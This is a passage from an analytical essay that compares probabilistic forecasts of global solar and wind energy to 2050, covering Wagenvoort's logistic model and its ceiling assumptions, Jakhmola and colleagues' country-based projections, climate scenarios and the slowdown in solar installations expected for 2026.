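Wagenvoort replaced the prior with a much more pessimistic one, whose median ceiling was only 18 PWh. After taking the solar data into account, the model still put the median ceiling at 66 PWh and the median forecast for 2050 at 63 PWh. The forecast is still for large growth, although the median is about a fifth lower than with the original prior. In a back-test from 2010, the median forecast was too low and the outcome for 2024 was only just inside the top of the 95% prediction interval, so there is no sign that the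 method exaggerates solar's growth.

Neither test shows what would happen to a technology that stalls early, because the prior is based on technologies that all grew until they reached a ceiling. This may not matter much for solar, which is already large, but it would matter more for an appliance in 5% of homes.

For shares, Wagenvoort suggests a prior in which every ceiling from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In the appliance example, suppose the early data fit any ceiling from 5% to 100% equally well. If adoption is fast, the fifty-year forecast then has a median of about 52% and a 90% interval from roughly 10% to 95%. The curve's shape and the range of speeds, both taken from past technologies, hardly affect the result after fifty years. To narrow the interval, the forecaster would need evidence about the final shares of comparable technologies, including those that stalled.

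### Why a constant ceiling is a problem after 2050

Wagenvoort keeps the ceilings constant, even though total energy use grows by about 2% a year, because solar has been growing by roughly 30% a year and wind by 20%. Raising the ceiling by 2% a year makes little difference while a technology is growing that fast and is far below its ceiling.

Once a technology's share of the market has levelled off, its use grows only as the market grows. If a constant ceiling were correct in 2050 and the market then grew by 2% a year, the ceiling would be 39% too low by 2075.

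In Wagenvoort's back-tests, natural gas and hydropower both rose above the forecast interval over thirty years because total energy use kept growing. A version of the model whose ceiling rises by 2% a year did much better, but that assumption would have failed for other sources. Oil grew by only about 1.3% a year over the last forty years of data, and nuclear output fell slightly from its peak.

The case for a constant ceiling is stronger for the 2030s than for 2050. In the median forecast, solar is already near its ceiling by 2050, and wind is almost halfway to its ceiling today. A rising ceiling lifts the median for wind from well below the typical climate scenario to the same level. The median for solar drops from 80 to about 60 PWh, although a rising ceiling should raise it. Wagenvoort attributes the drop to that version's lower prior for the ceiling.

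Forecasting shares of the energy market instead of amounts avoids some of these problems, but the two kinds of forecast are inconsistent. The share forecasts give solar just over half of the world's useful energy in 2050 and wind about a tenth. Combined with the forecast amounts of 80 PWh for solar and 5 PWh for wind, those shares imply totals of about 160 PWh and 50 PWh. This is partly because the model forecasts each technology separately, with nothing to make the totals consistent.

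### Climate scenarios and lower forecasts

In the median of 1,837 scenarios collected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, solar provides 7.7 PWh of useful energy in 2050, about a tenth of the thesis's median forecast. For wind, the typical scenario is higher than the forecast. These scenarios mostly explore the effects of different policies and costs, so their median is not a prediction, and the number of scenarios that share a result is weak evidence of how likely it is.

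The International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario has 24.2 TW of solar in 2050, which would deliver about 28 PWh of useful energy under the thesis's assumptions. That is far below the median forecast by Wagenvoort and colleagues but inside their 90% interval. The interval therefore doesn't fully support their claim that even the most aggressive scenarios from the IPCC and the agency are too pessimistic about solar.

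The thesis also cites other projections of 21.7 TW in 2050 and 84.5 TW in 2100. Its own median for 2050 is about 75 TW, so the other projections reach a similar level roughly half a century later. The disagreement is mostly about speed and would nearly disappear in a forecast for 2100.

Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, reach a much lower figure for solar. Their central projection is 21% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a 90% range from 10% to 47%. For onshore wind it is 26%, with a range from 16% to 47%.

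Their model uses the experience of individual countries instead of that of other technologies. By 2023, onshore wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90, and some of these had already passed a peak in yearly growth. The researchers simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each. Each country followed one logistic curve or two in succession, because growth in places such as China and Australia had sped up again after an apparent peak. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on these simulations to relate early national growth to later world growth, then applied it to the real national data.

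If world electricity generation doubled from its 2024 level to 62 PWh, 21% of it would be about 13 PWh. After the losses assumed in the thesis, that would leave about 10 PWh of useful energy, less than an eighth of the 85 PWh that Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast. Producing 85 PWh of useful energy from solar alone would take about three and a half times as much electricity as the world generated in 2024. For wind, the national model gives the higher figure, about 12 PWh, compared with a median of about 5 PWh in the thesis.

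The ranges overlap. The lower end of the August interval for solar, 18 PWh, would be about 37% of electricity if generation doubled, which is within the range of Jakhmola and colleagues. But their median and the August median are too far apart for both to be close to the actual outcome.

In a back-test with data up to 2015, the national model projected that solar would supply 4.8% of electricity in 2023, and the actual share was 5.3%. A logistic fitted to the world total projected 1.5%, and an exponential projected 12%. For onshore wind, the national model projected 7.8%, and the actual share was 7%. These results are good evidence for the method over eight years, when the ceiling had little effect.

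The evidence is weaker for 2050. In the central projection, solar's share rises from 19.6% in 2040 to 20.8% in 2050, and the matching logistic has a ceiling of 21%. The low forecast therefore depends on its ceiling as much as the high one does. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that their model projects growth rates, not saturation levels, and suggest adding ceilings for individual countries in future work.

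In a separate study of national growth, Jakhmola and colleagues report that once the early acceleration ends, wind and solar typically settle into a long phase of roughly steady growth, adding about 0.7 percentage points of a country's electricity a year. Even if growth is steady instead of S-shaped, the fifty-year forecast still depends on its speed. A country that started at 5% and kept that pace would reach 40% after fifty years. For solar, the middle half of countries ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points a year, which would give anything from 20% to 100%.

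Baumgärtner's thesis, *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (2025), re-examined recent models that forecast limits to solar and onshore wind, and concluded that many of their results were not robust. World deployment had not departed significantly from exponential growth, and there were no reliable signs of when it would. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have found the ceiling in the data, but it doesn't support a high ceiling over a moderate one, since growth toward either would look exponential at this stage. The thesis comes from the same Oxford research group as Wagenvoort's, so the two are not fully independent.

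New figures suggest that growth is slowing. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects the world to install 547 gigawatts of solar in 2026, down from 634 in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. The research company BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts, though as recently as August it forecast 649. Both attribute the fall mainly to China, where new rules make solar producers sell their power on the open market at much lower prices. BloombergNEF adds that several large markets are reaching saturation, and that operators have to switch solar plants off for more hours to protect the grid.

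Total capacity is still growing, but by roughly 19% in 2026 compared with 29% in 2025. Wagenvoort's data end in 2024, so refitting the forecast with these figures would probably lower it. It is hard to say by how much, because the model treats part of any single bad year as noise.

Both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027. One forecasts 632 gigawatts of new solar in 2030 and the other 658, about the same as in 2025. If yearly additions then stayed near 650 gigawatts, the world would have about 19 terawatts of solar by 2050, before subtracting worn-out panels. That would deliver 16 to 22 PWh of useful energy a year, depending on how much each panel produces. This range is near the bottom of the August interval, but roughly twice the central projection of Jakhmola and colleagues if electricity generation doubles.

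A forecaster who assumed that yearly additions peaked in 2025 would put the logistic's midpoint there and get a much lower ceiling of 5.7 TW, about twice the capacity at the end of that year. Under the agency's outlook, solar capacity would pass that level soon after 2030.
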